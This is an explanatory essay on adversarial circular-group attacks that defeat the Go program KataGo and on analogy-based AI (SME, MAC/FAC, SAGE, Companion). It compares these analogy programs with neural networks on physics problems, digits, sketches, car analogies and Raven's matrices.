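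A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or a huge number of undiscovered errors. The results so far are somewhere in between. Nearly all reliable attacks use a ring, but nobody has managed to train a network to handle rings in general by giving it particular examples.

### Why circular groups cause errors

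Self-play may produce too few circular groups for the networks to learn from. According to KataGo's developer, such groups are normally very rare, and a program that plays only against itself has no opponent who tries to create them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the programs known to be vulnerable seem to have trained that way. They also found that the weakness appeared early in their own training runs and grew as the networks became stronger. However, a shortage of examples does not explain why the networks learned so little about circular groups in general once they had some.

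KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so the network may have to judge a large group by passing information from stone to stone. A rule like this could work for a chain with two ends but fail for a ring, for instance by counting the same liberties again when the information has gone all the way round. The one-stone experiment fits this idea well, but it doesn't show what the rule is. The local rule and the gap in the data could both contribute to the failure. If rings hardly ever occur in training, a rule that fails only on rings causes few errors there, and training does little to correct it.

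Researchers used the vision transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness, because each transformer layer can combine information from distant parts of the board. The program won two of three games against professionals but lost 78 per cent of games to the fine-tuned attacker. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although a transformer could still learn a local rule.

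The transformer had only 16 layers, and a much deeper one might do better. But it was also vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board, where it has less distance to cover. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers built a position that Black was winning, and the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to open the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. Tseng and colleagues also mention a 2024 network that combines convolution with a transformer. It made fewer errors on circular positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still made some.

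The distance to the capture can explain at most part of why the attacks work. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, a reader suggested that the network can't foresee a capture so many moves away. More search does help. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. Attackers trained against more search also set their traps earlier, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. But in five other positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Distance also can't explain the one-stone experiment, where opening the ring changed the evaluation without moving the danger further away.

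### From average strength to the worst case

A Go rating summarises a player's average results and is based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption fails here, because the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but professionals would easily beat the attacker.

There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be harder to exploit. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players get stronger. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited either weakness during KataGo's three years of public use.

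A stronger program can be more vulnerable than a weaker one. Partway through its training, the attacker was beating the later versions of KataGo without search but losing more and more often to an early version. When it was far ahead, the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones, though it did not seem to recognize the trap.

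KataGo's rating is still a good guide to how it will do in ordinary games. Its worst results only appear when someone looks for them, and failing to find any is weak evidence of safety. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used a lot of search. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they might have concluded that search was enough to protect KataGo.

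### Would learning by analogy have avoided this?

The circular attack looks like good evidence for analogical reasoning. A person who has seen a few surrounded groups understands that a ring can be surrounded too. A program that stored those cases as relations, such as "White surrounds this group" and "this group has fewer liberties than that one", might also match them to a ring, because the relations don't depend on the group's shape.

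However, no analogical program plays Go anywhere near KataGo's level, so nobody has made the comparison. A fair test would need an analogical program of similar strength and an attacker trained specifically against it. Showing that a weak program survives this particular attack would not be enough, since the early version of KataGo sometimes survived it without recognising the danger.

Such a program might have other weaknesses. Its description of a position would have to include the relations that matter, which are not always obvious. In one of Pelrine's games, the ring still had several liberties when it was already beyond saving, so simply counting liberties would have missed the danger. The program could also match the ring to a safe group that looks similar and infer that the ring is safe. It would then need something like KataGo's search to find the mistake.

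The rule against early passing is a small example of what explicit knowledge can achieve. It completely stopped the first attack without any training examples, and the second attacker never won by the passing trick. But the rule covered only passing, and KataGo, playing at 4,096 visits with the rule in place, still lost 95.7 per cent of its games to the circular attack.

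## How the structure-mapping engine reasons from examples

A program that reasons by analogy needs rules for deciding which parts of two cases correspond. The structure-mapping engine (SME) takes its rules from the theory Gentner published in 1983.

Gentner and Forbus use an example from Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who objected when the US Supreme Court struck down parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2013. She compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. A statute looks nothing like an umbrella, but both prevent a harm, and in both cases people treat the absence of that harm as a reason to get rid of the protection.

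### What makes a good match

The theory puts three main constraints on a match. The example of Fido chasing Fluffy relied on two of them, one-to-one correspondence (each item has at most one partner) and parallel connectivity (when two statements match, the things that fill the same roles in them must match too). The third, systematicity, is a preference for relations that form a connected system over the same number of isolated ones. A higher-order relation usually connects them, linking whole statements instead of objects, as *cause* links one event to another.

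Systematicity matters because connections are what make an analogy useful for prediction. If two situations share ten unrelated facts, nothing follows about an eleventh.

By default, SME matches two relations only if they have the same name. It can match quantities with different names, such as pressure and temperature, if this makes a larger match possible.

### Water flow and heat flow in three stages

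Gentner and Forbus explain the engine with an analogy from physics teaching. In the base, water flows from a large beaker through a pipe to a small vial. In the target, heat flows from warm coffee along a metal bar to an ice cube. The engine receives both situations as lists of statements.

| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(pressure of beaker, pressure of vial) | GREATER(temperature of coffee, temperature of ice cube) |
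| GREATER(diameter of beaker, diameter of vial) | |
| FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe) | FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar) |
| CAUSE(the pressure difference, the flow) | |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |

In the first stage, SME makes every possible match between statements with the same relation, without checking whether the matches are compatible. The temperature difference matches both the pressure difference and the difference in diameter. The two flows match, and so do the statements that water and coffee are liquids. SME then matches the things that the matched statements relate. The match between the flows, for instance, pairs water with heat, the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube and the pipe with the bar. Some of the matches contradict each other, since SME has now paired water with both heat and coffee.

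In the second stage, SME collects the local matches into clusters that contain no contradictions, and scores them. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, in *The SME algorithm, version 4*, give the scoring rule. A match starts with 0.0005 points if it pairs two objects or two statements with the same relation, and with 0.0002 if it pairs two different quantities. It then receives eight times the score of every match directly above it, which means every match between statements that contain it:

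score(*m*) = start(*m*) + 8 × Σ score(matches directly above *m*)

The match between the pressure difference and the temperature difference has no match above it, so it scores 0.0005. One level down, the match between the beaker's pressure and the coffee's temperature scores 0.0002 + 8 × 0.0005 = 0.0042. The beaker and the coffee also appear in the two flow statements, whose match scores 0.0005, so the beaker-coffee match scores 0.0005 + 8 × (0.0042 + 0.0005) = 0.0381. The diameter match would add more, but it contradicts the pressure match, and SME counts only one of them. Water and coffee, which match only as liquids, score 0.0045.

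If the target also had a CAUSE statement, the shared structure would have one more level at the top, and the score for the beaker and the coffee would rise from 0.0381 to 0.3261. SME implements systematicity in this way, by giving high scores to objects at the bottom of a deep structure that both cases share.

Gentner and Forbus report the cluster scores on a different scale. The cluster with the pressure difference and the flow has a score of 0.98, the one with the diameters 0.02, and the one with the liquids 0.0004. The pressure difference and the flow are in the same cluster because the CAUSE statement in the base includes both.

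In the third stage, SME starts from the best cluster and adds any others that fit, but none do here. Matching the diameters would require the coffee's temperature, which is already matched, and matching the liquids would require water, which is already matched to heat.

SME draws candidate inferences from statements that have no partner in the target. CAUSE has none, but both of its parts do, so SME replaces each part with its partner to produce the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. When an unmatched statement mentions an object that has no partner, SME inserts a placeholder meaning "something like" that object. Scientists who once explained heat by analogy with water similarly supposed that there was a heat fluid, caloric.

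SME treats the two cases symmetrically until it projects inferences, which predicts that people will be slow to notice when a comparison runs in the wrong direction. Phillip Wolff and Gentner tested this with metaphors that make sense in only one direction, such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers". People who had to answer within half a second rated the reversed versions as just as comprehensible as the normal ones, although they rejected scrambled sentences. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the normal direction. This is good evidence that SME resembles human comparison, but it doesn't show how useful SME is for building AI.

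### Why SME settles for an approximate answer

Finding the best match between two networks of relations is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially longer as the networks grow, at least in the worst cases. Ten objects can be paired with ten others in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty with twenty in about 2.4 × 10^18. The original SME of 1986 tried all consistent combinations of clusters, so it was certain to find the best one, but the work could grow with the factorial of the number of clusters.

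*Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes the greedy method that replaced SME's earlier one. SME sorts the clusters by score, takes the best, and then goes down the list, adding each cluster that does not contradict those already chosen. It never undoes a choice. If each case has *n* items, there are at most about *n*² clusters, and sorting them takes time of order *n*² log *n*. Going from 100 items to 200 multiplies that bound by about 4.6. In practice SME takes much less time, because two cases that share a lot of connected structure produce a few large clusters instead of many small ones.

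The greedy method can miss the best match. In a 1990 test on 56 analogies, it found the same best mapping as the exhaustive method in 52. In the other four, many large clusters contradicted one another, which gave the greedy method more chances to choose wrongly. SME can return up to three mappings, as long as the others score within 20 per cent of the best. A larger program can then try another mapping if the first isn't useful.

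### Finding a case in memory

A retrieval program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen", selects cases for SME to compare in two steps. It first reduces every case to a list of how often each relation, attribute and quantity occurs in it, as a share of the total. These lists leave out how the statements connect. MAC/FAC multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results to estimate, with little computation, how many local matches SME would find. SME then does a full comparison of the case with the highest estimate, and of up to two more if their estimates are close.

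The heat-flow description above contains GREATER, FLOW and LIQUID once each and temperature twice, so the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Comparing it with the water-flow description gives an estimate of 0.09. Suppose memory also holds a case about breakfast, in which the tea is hotter than the milk and both are liquids. That comparison gives 0.2 × 0.2 for GREATER, 0.4 × 0.4 for temperature and 0.2 × 0.4 for LIQUID, or 0.28. The breakfast case scores much higher, so the water case might never reach SME, even though nothing in the breakfast case flows and it can't explain what happens to the ice cube.

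### Merging cases into a concept

A third program, SAGE, builds general concepts from examples. For each concept, it keeps a pool of generalisations and of examples it has not yet merged into a generalisation. When a new example arrives, MAC/FAC retrieves the most similar item in the pool. If SME's score for the pair is above a threshold, SAGE merges the two, puts placeholders where their objects differ, and records how often each fact has occurred.

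Suppose SAGE learns the concept of flow from three cases similar enough to merge: water runs from a tank down to a bucket, air escapes from a tyre into a room, and a pump pushes oil from a drum into a can beside it.

| Fact | Water | Air | Oil | Probability after two cases | Probability after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure is higher at the source | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The pressure difference causes the flow | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
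| The substance is a liquid | yes | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| The source is above the destination | yes | no | no | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Suppose a fourth case describes gas flowing out of a cylinder but does not mention pressure. SME can match it to the generalisation and infer that the pressure is higher in the cylinder, because the source had the higher pressure in every earlier case. With so few cases, however, the probabilities can be misleading. If the tyre and the drum had also happened to be above their destinations, height would have a probability of 1.0 as well, and the cases in the pool would not show whether pressure or height caused the flow.

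SAGE stores an example separately if it isn't similar enough to anything in the pool. After processing a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch, it has a generalisation that people would recognise as a songbird. It stores a stork separately until it processes a heron and an egret, then combines the three into a second generalisation within the same concept.

People can read the generalisations that SAGE learns. *Analogy as the Swiss Army Knife of Human-like Learning* (Forbus, 2024) prints part of one learned from sketches of aeroplanes. In it, one part of the drawing has a tiny area (probability 1.0) and an elliptical shape (0.75), and lies above a certain other part (0.5). A reader still has to work out which part of an aeroplane each label stands for.

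Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, cite two direct comparisons with other methods to show that such learning needs little data. In the first, seven-month-old infants had learned a simple grammatical pattern from 16 examples, each played three times. SAGE's predecessor learned a structural pattern from the same number, while neural network models needed orders of magnitude more. The second task was to judge whether a statement such as "Barack Obama's nationality is American" is likely to be true. SAGE combined with a statistical method matched the best systems of 2015 with orders of magnitude fewer examples. The data already consisted of relations between named things, and Forbus, Liang and Rabkina suspect that keeping them in that form gave the advantage. The advantage may therefore be much smaller for photographs or ordinary text, where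 a program has to find the relations first.

Learning from a few examples does not guarantee high accuracy. Forbus and Hinrichs report in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* that SAGE identified geographical features in a strategy game, such as bays and isthmuses, with 62 per cent accuracy. It reached 77 per cent after researchers extended it to use near misses, which are examples of one concept that closely resemble another.

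### Physics problems and games

The Companion architecture combines the three analogy programs with rule-based reasoning and Cyc, a large database of general knowledge. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which writes the Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students, tested a Companion on part of the mechanics material in the physics exam. The system could solve equations and had some general strategies, but it started with no physics equations and had to get them from worked solutions.

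One problem asks how far a ball dropped from a 100-metre building has fallen after four seconds. The answer is 80 metres, or half of 10 × 4². ETS varied such problems in six ways:

- small changes to the numbers, such as an 81-metre building
- changes large enough to alter what happens, such as a 10-metre building
- a question about a different quantity
- additional events that don't matter
- different everyday objects
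- problems that combine two simpler ones

With the 10-metre building, the ball lands after about 1.4 seconds, so a program that reused the old solution unchanged would put the ball 70 metres below ground.

For each kind of variation, the Companion first took five quizzes of four problems and received the worked solutions after each quiz. It then took four more quizzes with the varied problems, again receiving the solutions after each one. For a baseline, ETS then erased what the Companion had learned and gave it only the last four quizzes. ETS did this five times for each kind of variation, with new problems each time. On every problem, the Companion retrieved an earlier solution and rejected it if it involved a different kind of event, such as throwing instead of dropping. Otherwise, it used the candidate inferences to find equations and assumptions. If it found no relevant solution, it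 gave up without guessing.

According to Forbus and colleagues, the Companion quickly transferred what it had learned in all six conditions. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina report that one or two earlier examples were enough. This is fairly strong evidence for learning from few cases, because an outside organisation wrote the problems and ran the test. But all the variations stayed close to the original problems, and the Companion did not have to read any English, because ETS and Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, supplied the problems and solutions in formal logic.

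The Companion saw at most 36 task examples in a run and had no earlier training data, but it relied on a lot of hand-built knowledge. The part of Cyc that Forbus's group uses includes more than 118,000 attributes, 23,550 relations between two things and 4,786 relations among three. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, used many task examples and little hand-built knowledge.

Thomas Hinrichs and Forbus tested transfer between games in *Transfer Learning Through Analogy in Games* (2011). A Companion learned one game and then used an analogy with it to learn a related game faster. The games could use different names for similar relations, which is a problem for SME because it normally matches only identical relations. Hinrichs and Forbus used two techniques to match relations that differed. With minimal ascension, two relations may match if they both fall under the same slightly broader relation. For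 example, racing after someone and texting someone repeatedly are both ways of pursuing them. With metamapping, SME first matches the relations of one game to those of the other, and the program then uses these matches to translate the rest of what it knows about the first game into the terms of the second.

An external evaluation with many unfamiliar pairs of games supported both techniques. Hinrichs and Forbus concluded that a major benefit of analogy was that the program had to generalise less from the first game before applying what it had learned to the second. However, the experiments measured whether analogy speeds up learning, and they give no reason to think a Companion could play chess or Go at AlphaZero's level.

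### Where analogies go wrong

The breakfast example showed how MAC/FAC can retrieve a case that shares vocabulary with the problem but not its structure. People make the same mistake. In a study that Gentner describes in *Analogy* (2025), participants had to argue for a course of action in a situation analogous to the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film in their argument, compared with only 30 per cent when it did not.

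This bias suits a model of human memory but hinders a program meant to solve problems. It does less harm in everyday life than in experiments, because things that look alike often work alike. Experts also become better at retrieving cases by their structure. A program can reject a bad retrieval after SME compares the two cases, as the Companion did with throwing and dropping, but it can't use a good case it never retrieved.

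Candidate inferences can be false even when the case is right and the mapping is sensible. Forbus and colleagues compare a block on a spring with a pendulum. Both have a restoring force and a frequency of oscillation, and the mapping produces the correct inference that the force causes the pendulum to swing. It also produces the false inference that the Earth is made of something like steel, because it matches the Earth to the spring, which is made of steel.

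The water analogy has a similar problem. By default, SME carries over a leftover statement if just one object in it has a partner. Water matches heat, so SME carries over LIQUID(water) and infers that heat is a liquid. A stricter setting, which requires whole statements to overlap, would block this inference and keep the one about the temperature difference, but strict settings also block true inferences. SME scores each inference by how much of the mapping supports it and how much of the inference is new. These scores depend only on structure, so rejecting the inference that heat is a liquid requires knowledge from another source.

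The result also depends on how the modeller describes the two cases. If the target description used TRANSFERS instead of FLOWS for the heat, the two events would not match by default. If it listed the coffee before the heat in the FLOWS statement, SME would pair water with coffee. If the base description did not include CAUSE, SME would have no causal explanation to carry over. Forbus and colleagues call this problem tailorability, and warn that modellers may unknowingly choose a description that gives the result they want. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues published the program's code and the descriptions from their experiments in *Structure-Mapping Engine, Version 4*, so other people can change a description and check whether the match still holds.

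### Who does the work, SME or the people who describe the cases?

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that programs like SME leave out the difficult part of analogy, which is picking out the few relations that matter from everything one could notice about a situation. In their view, researchers who give a program two short descriptions that already contain those relations in matching form have done most of the thinking themselves.

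The water example shows why this objection is serious. A large part of the insight is treating heat as something that flows from one place to another, and the target already contained the word FLOW before SME started.

Chalmers and his co-authors also argued that no single description of a thing suits every analogy. Someone who compares DNA to a zipper thinks of two strands that separate, while someone who compares it to a computer program thinks of coded instructions. They concluded that a program can't finish describing the cases before it starts to match them. Hofstadter's group built programs that describe and match cases at the same time, such as Copycat, which solves analogy puzzles about strings of letters.

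Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson replied in 1998 that matching can be a separate process and still start before the descriptions are finished. A larger program can run SME, examine the result, revise the descriptions and run SME again. They also pointed out that Copycat's designers had built its concepts by hand for one small domain of letters, whereas SME applies the same matching process to any subject.

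The argument about alternating between matching and describing is convincing within limits. SME can extend a mapping when new facts arrive, and some of the programs built around it change their descriptions when a comparison fails. For example, one that solves visual puzzles switches from describing whole shapes to describing their edges. But these programs can only choose among the kinds of description their designers provided. Copycat has the same limitation, so this isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

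Gentner and Forbus wrote in 2025 that other programs have produced most of SME's inputs for the past two decades, which answers part of the 1992 objection. If a program converts drawings into relations in the same way for several tasks, researchers can't easily adjust each description until the analogy works. The physics test made such adjustments harder still, because ETS didn't know how the Companion solved problems.

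However, with automatic input, people still do much of the work at an earlier stage. People chose the spatial relations that the drawing program can detect, built Cyc's vocabulary, and often rewrote stories in simplified English before a language program could process them. They also list relations that are too common to start a match in a given subject, such as the equals sign in physics. Without that list, SME would have made almost three times as many local matches in a set of thermodynamics problems.

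Researchers are therefore less open than in 1992 to the charge that they rig individual examples, but the objection still applies to the claim that analogy needs little data. SME can learn from one or two cases when a person or another program has already described them in the same terms. ETS described its old and new physics problems in a common vocabulary, so the Companion did not have to discover that two differently worded situations were alike. The game experiments are more informative here because the program had to work out for itself which relations corresponded.

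## Visual tests with few and with many training examples

Recognizing handwritten digits is one of the few tasks on which researchers have tried both kinds of program. The standard collection, MNIST, has 60,000 small grey images for training and 10,000 for testing, and good neural networks classify more than 99 per cent of the test images correctly. In *Human-like Sketch Object Recognition via Analogical Learning*, Chen, Rabkina and colleagues (2019) used SME, MAC/FAC and SAGE on MNIST and argued that analogy needs several orders of magnitude fewer examples than deep learning.

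### Turning digits into relations

SME can't compare pixels, so a program called CogSketch first converts each image into statements. It thins the pen strokes to lines and traces them, then looks for edges and closed loops of edges. It cuts each loop into segments where the outline bends inwards, and describes every segment by five attributes with rough values such as small, medium or large. One possible attribute is solidity, the segment's area divided by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. A full disc has a solidity of 1, and a thin crescent's is much lower. Other statements record which segments connect, and which lie above, to the left of or inside others.

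After this step, the program treats a digit like any other case and gives a new image the label of the most similar stored item.

With 10, 100 and 500 examples per digit, the analogy program's accuracy was 54.9, 76.24 and 85.03 per cent. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small neural network design from 1998, which reached 98.3 per cent with 1,500 examples per digit and 99.2 per cent with 6,000. LeNet-5 went through its examples 20 times, while the analogy program went through them once. They report that they could not get LeNet-5 above chance with fewer than 1,000 examples per digit.

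The analogy program's mistakes are fairly easy to understand. It often confused twos with fives because CogSketch sometimes described both as a top curve connected to a bottom curve. It mistook some nines for fours because both have a closed loop at the top, and the attributes did not always distinguish a round loop from a triangular one. In both cases, the descriptions left out the differences SME needed to tell the digits apart.

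### What neural networks learn from ten digits

Other researchers have trained small networks on very few images of digits, and their results contradict the claim about LeNet-5. In *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods*, Hlynsson, Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2019) used two networks of a similar type without tuning them for the task. Both classified about 80 per cent of the test digits correctly after training on ten examples of each digit. In exploratory notes, the science writer Michael Nielsen reports 86.5 per cent for a network much like LeNet-5, also with ten examples per digit. Adding copies of the training images shifted by one pixel raised this to 92 per cent.

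The best result with ten randomly chosen examples is 95.1 per cent, which *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) reports for an ordinary network used only as a baseline for another method. With 100 examples per digit, *LDMNet* (2017) reports between 93.4 and 96.7 per cent, depending on the technique used to stop the network from memorising its examples.

The table combines these results, leaving out the ones with shifted copies.

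| Examples per digit | Analogy | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 57–65% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 80–95% |
| 50 | not tested | 90–98% |
| 100 | 76.2% | 93–97% |
| 500 | 85.0% | about 97% |

Networks with one example of each digit did slightly better than the analogy program with ten. Nielsen also tried a nearest-neighbour method, which stores the examples and labels a new image according to the stored images with the most similar pixels. With ten examples per digit, it was right 70 per cent of the time. So even a simple method of comparing images with stored examples worked better with pixels than with CogSketch's relations.

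Forbus, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid primal sketch*, repeat that LeNet-5 performs at chance with fewer than 1,000 examples per digit, and cite this to demonstrate analogy's data efficiency. The chance-level performance is most likely due to a problem with how the network was trained. Twenty passes through the training data may be too few for a hundred images, but with 500 examples per digit they amount to 100,000 presentations, and similar networks learn the task well from 500 examples per digit.

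Forbus and colleagues found that the analogy program improved little beyond 500 examples per digit, so it levels off far below the networks and below the 96.8 and 97.8 per cent that people scored in two trials. MNIST isn't a demanding test. According to *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020), even a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixels, gets more than 90 per cent right with the full training set.

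MNIST puts CogSketch at a disadvantage because the dataset's makers shrank the original scans to suit the neural networks of the time, which blurred the edges that CogSketch needs. The program might do better on the original scans, but Chen and colleagues had not tried them.

The count of ten examples leaves out some of the help the analogy program received. The researchers listed eight attributes after looking at the datasets, and a search then picked the five that best distinguished the categories. They also set the thresholds for cutting up shapes by experimenting on pilot data. Some of this hand-built knowledge came from the same kind of images as the test.

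Counting examples is no easier for the networks. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave a network ten labelled examples of each digit, and it misclassified 5.44 per cent of the test images. When they let it use all the training images as well, but without labels for the rest, the error fell to 0.55 per cent. Their method runs each image *x* through the network several times, randomly switching off different units each time, and adds to the training error

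Σ ‖*f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*x*)‖²

where *f*ⱼ(*x*) and *f*ₖ(*x*) are the network's outputs on two of the runs, and the sum covers every pair of runs. The term is small when the network gives the same answer each time, whatever that answer is, so it needs no label. A second term rewards the network for choosing one digit clearly, since otherwise it could be consistent by never committing itself. A person labelled only 100 images, but the network learned from 60,000.

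### Colouring books, with nine pictures of each thing

Digits vary little compared with most things people draw. For a harder test, Chen and colleagues collected pictures from children's colouring books, ten for each of 19 categories of animals and everyday objects. The pictures range from realistic to cartoonish and show their subjects from different sides, and some of the animals wear hats. The programs learned from nine pictures in each category and were tested on the tenth, and the researchers repeated this until every picture had been tested once.

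The 2025 paper adds results for ResNet50, a much deeper network than LeNet-5, and for a version of the analogy program that compares drawings part by part.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 5.26% |
| ResNet50, trained only on these pictures | 10.53% |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 21.05% |
| Analogy | 29.47% |
| Analogy, part by part | 37.37% |

Guessing gives one correct answer in 19, or 5.26 per cent, so LeNet-5 learned nothing useful. But given the digit results, its failure is weak evidence about neural networks in general. The pretrained ResNet50, a better baseline, got 40 of the 190 pictures right, against 56 for the original analogy program and 71 for the part-by-part version. Luck could account for some of the original program's lead over ResNet50, but the part-by-part version's larger lead is harder to attribute to luck.

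The part-by-part program describes a drawing at three levels, starting with the outline and moving inwards. It uses the outline to select a few likely categories, narrows them down with the larger parts, and compares the smallest parts only for the remaining categories. It also favors matching each part to a different stored part, so that an aircraft's two wings don't both match the same one. The original program did well on simple objects such as mittens and pencils, but could not distinguish butterflies from ice cream.

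Analogy therefore has some advantage here, at least over the networks in the table. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because nobody reports trying the easy improvements that helped Nielsen with digits, such as adding shifted copies of the training images. A recent model trained on both pictures and text would also be much harder to beat, and might recognise a mitten without any examples from the colouring books.

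Pretraining doesn't always help a network. It doubled ResNet50's score on the colouring books, but features learned from photographs are apparently not much use for reading digits. Nielsen got only 83 per cent on digits with features from a network trained on 1.28 million photographs, which was less than he got with his small network trained on ten examples of each digit.

Forbus and colleagues also tested the part-by-part program on 20,000 sketches, 80 in each of 250 categories. It classified 69.85 per cent correctly. A neural network from 2015 had reached 75.42 per cent after going through the training sketches 80 times. The analogy program processed each sketch once and ran without graphics processors, so training it took little computation. But it learned from thousands of examples, so this result tells us more about the computation needed for training than about learning from a few examples.

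### Letting neural networks do the seeing

Tracing lines works for sketches but not for photographs, where shadows and textures also produce edges. In the hybrid primal sketch, neural networks find the objects in a photograph, draw a boundary around each and label it. CogSketch treats the boundaries as if a person had drawn them and computes how the objects relate. SAGE then learns from those relations.

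One test used 5,000 photographs and 70 relations, such as one thing wearing another. When people supplied the correct boundaries and labels for the objects, the system's 50 best guesses included 52.38 per cent of the relations it was supposed to find. When a neural network had to find the objects, this fell to 16.12 per cent. Forbus and colleagues report that both results were competitive with those of other systems, but the drop shows how much the analogical part depends on its input.

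In one of SAGE's generalisations for "wears", the item overlaps the person, is small by comparison, and is most likely to be trousers, shoes, jeans or shorts. A reader could spot a bad rule in such a description, such as the item always being to the left of the person, before it causes an error. The networks that drew the boundaries are still hard to inspect.

The paper's newest experiment uses food-web diagrams, in which arrows show which animals eat which. Neural networks find the text, arrows and pictures, and the system then connects each arrow to whatever is closest to its ends. The researchers measured success by F1, a score that is high only if a system finds most of the true relations and reports few false ones. On 490 diagrams, the system scored 56.0 per cent, compared with 66.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 76.7 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the researchers added the system's list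 of relations to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 75.9, while Gemini's improved by less than a point. Both companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones.

These figures are good evidence that an explicit list of relations can help a model that reads diagrams poorly, but not evidence for learning by analogy, because the system connected the arrows by distance and did not compare the diagrams with earlier ones. Forbus and colleagues call the system training-free. It was not trained on food webs, but its components had been trained. One of them, Meta's Segment Anything Model, had learned from over a billion outlines in 11 million images.

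### Analogies between pictures of cars

*Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested analogy solving rather than object recognition, using computer-generated pictures of cars. Each problem shows a whole car (A), a piece of that car (B) and a whole car of another type (C). The task is to choose the picture (D) that relates to C as B relates to A. If A is a sedan and B shows its door and window, the right answer is the door and window of the car in C. The three wrong answers show a different piece of the right car, the right piece of the wrong car, and a different piece of the wrong car.

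The researchers gave these problems to 79 people and three programs. Two were neural networks that learned from 27,000 solved car analogies. The third, the part-based model, also contains a neural network, but this one learned only to identify the type of a car and to label its parts, from 30,000 labelled images. The model never trained on an analogy. It turns each picture into a list *f*, which gives the share of the picture that each kind of part takes up and the type of car, and chooses the D with the smallest value of

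1 − cos(*f*_B − *f*_A, *f*_D − *f*_C)

The cosine is 1 when the change from C to D goes in exactly the same direction as the change from A to B. Suppose there are only three kinds of part, and the first car, A, is 30 per cent doors, 10 per cent wheels and 60 per cent everything else. If B shows just a door, the change from A to B is (0.7, −0.1, −0.6). If the second car, C, is 25, 15 and 60 per cent of the same parts, the change from C to a picture of its door is (0.75, −0.15, −0.6), and the change to a picture of its wheel is (−0.25, 0.85, −0.6). The cosines are about 0.998 for the door and 0.10 for the wheel, so the model chooses the door.

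People and the part-based model both chose correctly 61 per cent of the time. The two networks scored 53 and 38 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent. People and the part-based model did worse on the same kinds of problem, such as those where the cars faced different ways or where the piece was hidden in the picture of the whole car.

The researchers then removed the pictures of the whole cars, so the problems could no longer be solved by analogy. The part-based model and the weaker network fell to chance, but the better network still got 53 per cent. It had found a shortcut that its score on the full problems did not reveal. It was probably choosing the picture that looked most like B without being identical to it.

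The two approaches used similar numbers of images or problems, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The part-based model had learned to recognise the parts of a car, which is useful for many tasks, and its designers had built in the comparison. The networks had to learn both the parts and the comparison from solved problems, and one of them learned something easier instead. Ichien and colleagues conclude that training on large numbers of analogies of one type is unlikely to produce analogical reasoning that generalises. Two networks and one kind of puzzle are not much support for such a broad conclusion, but the test with missing pictures is convincing evidence that the network that failed it had not learned to reason by analogy.

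The part-based model subtracts lists of numbers instead of matching relations one by one as SME does. Subtraction is enough when every analogy is between a whole and one of its parts, but the formula can't represent one relation causing another.

### Raven's matrices and their answer choices

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938, the test taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and chooses the pattern that completes it. Andrew Lovett and Forbus built a model that solves these problems by analogy, using CogSketch and SME. Chen and colleagues report that the model performs at the 75th percentile for American adults.

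The model doesn't need a large set of solved matrices, but it depends heavily on what its designers built in. According to *Spatial Routines for Sketches* (2019), CogSketch can describe a drawing as edges, objects or groups of objects, and its symbols remain linked to the drawing so that a program can take further measurements from it. Researchers combine these operations into a routine for each type of task.

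Neural networks have reached human-level scores on similar problems after extensive practice. Ichien and colleagues mention two computer-generated collections, one with 1.42 million problems and one with 70,000, and note that the networks succeed only when the test problems closely resemble the training problems. People taking the test get only general instructions. Extensive practice would defeat the test's purpose, which is to measure how well someone handles unfamiliar problems.

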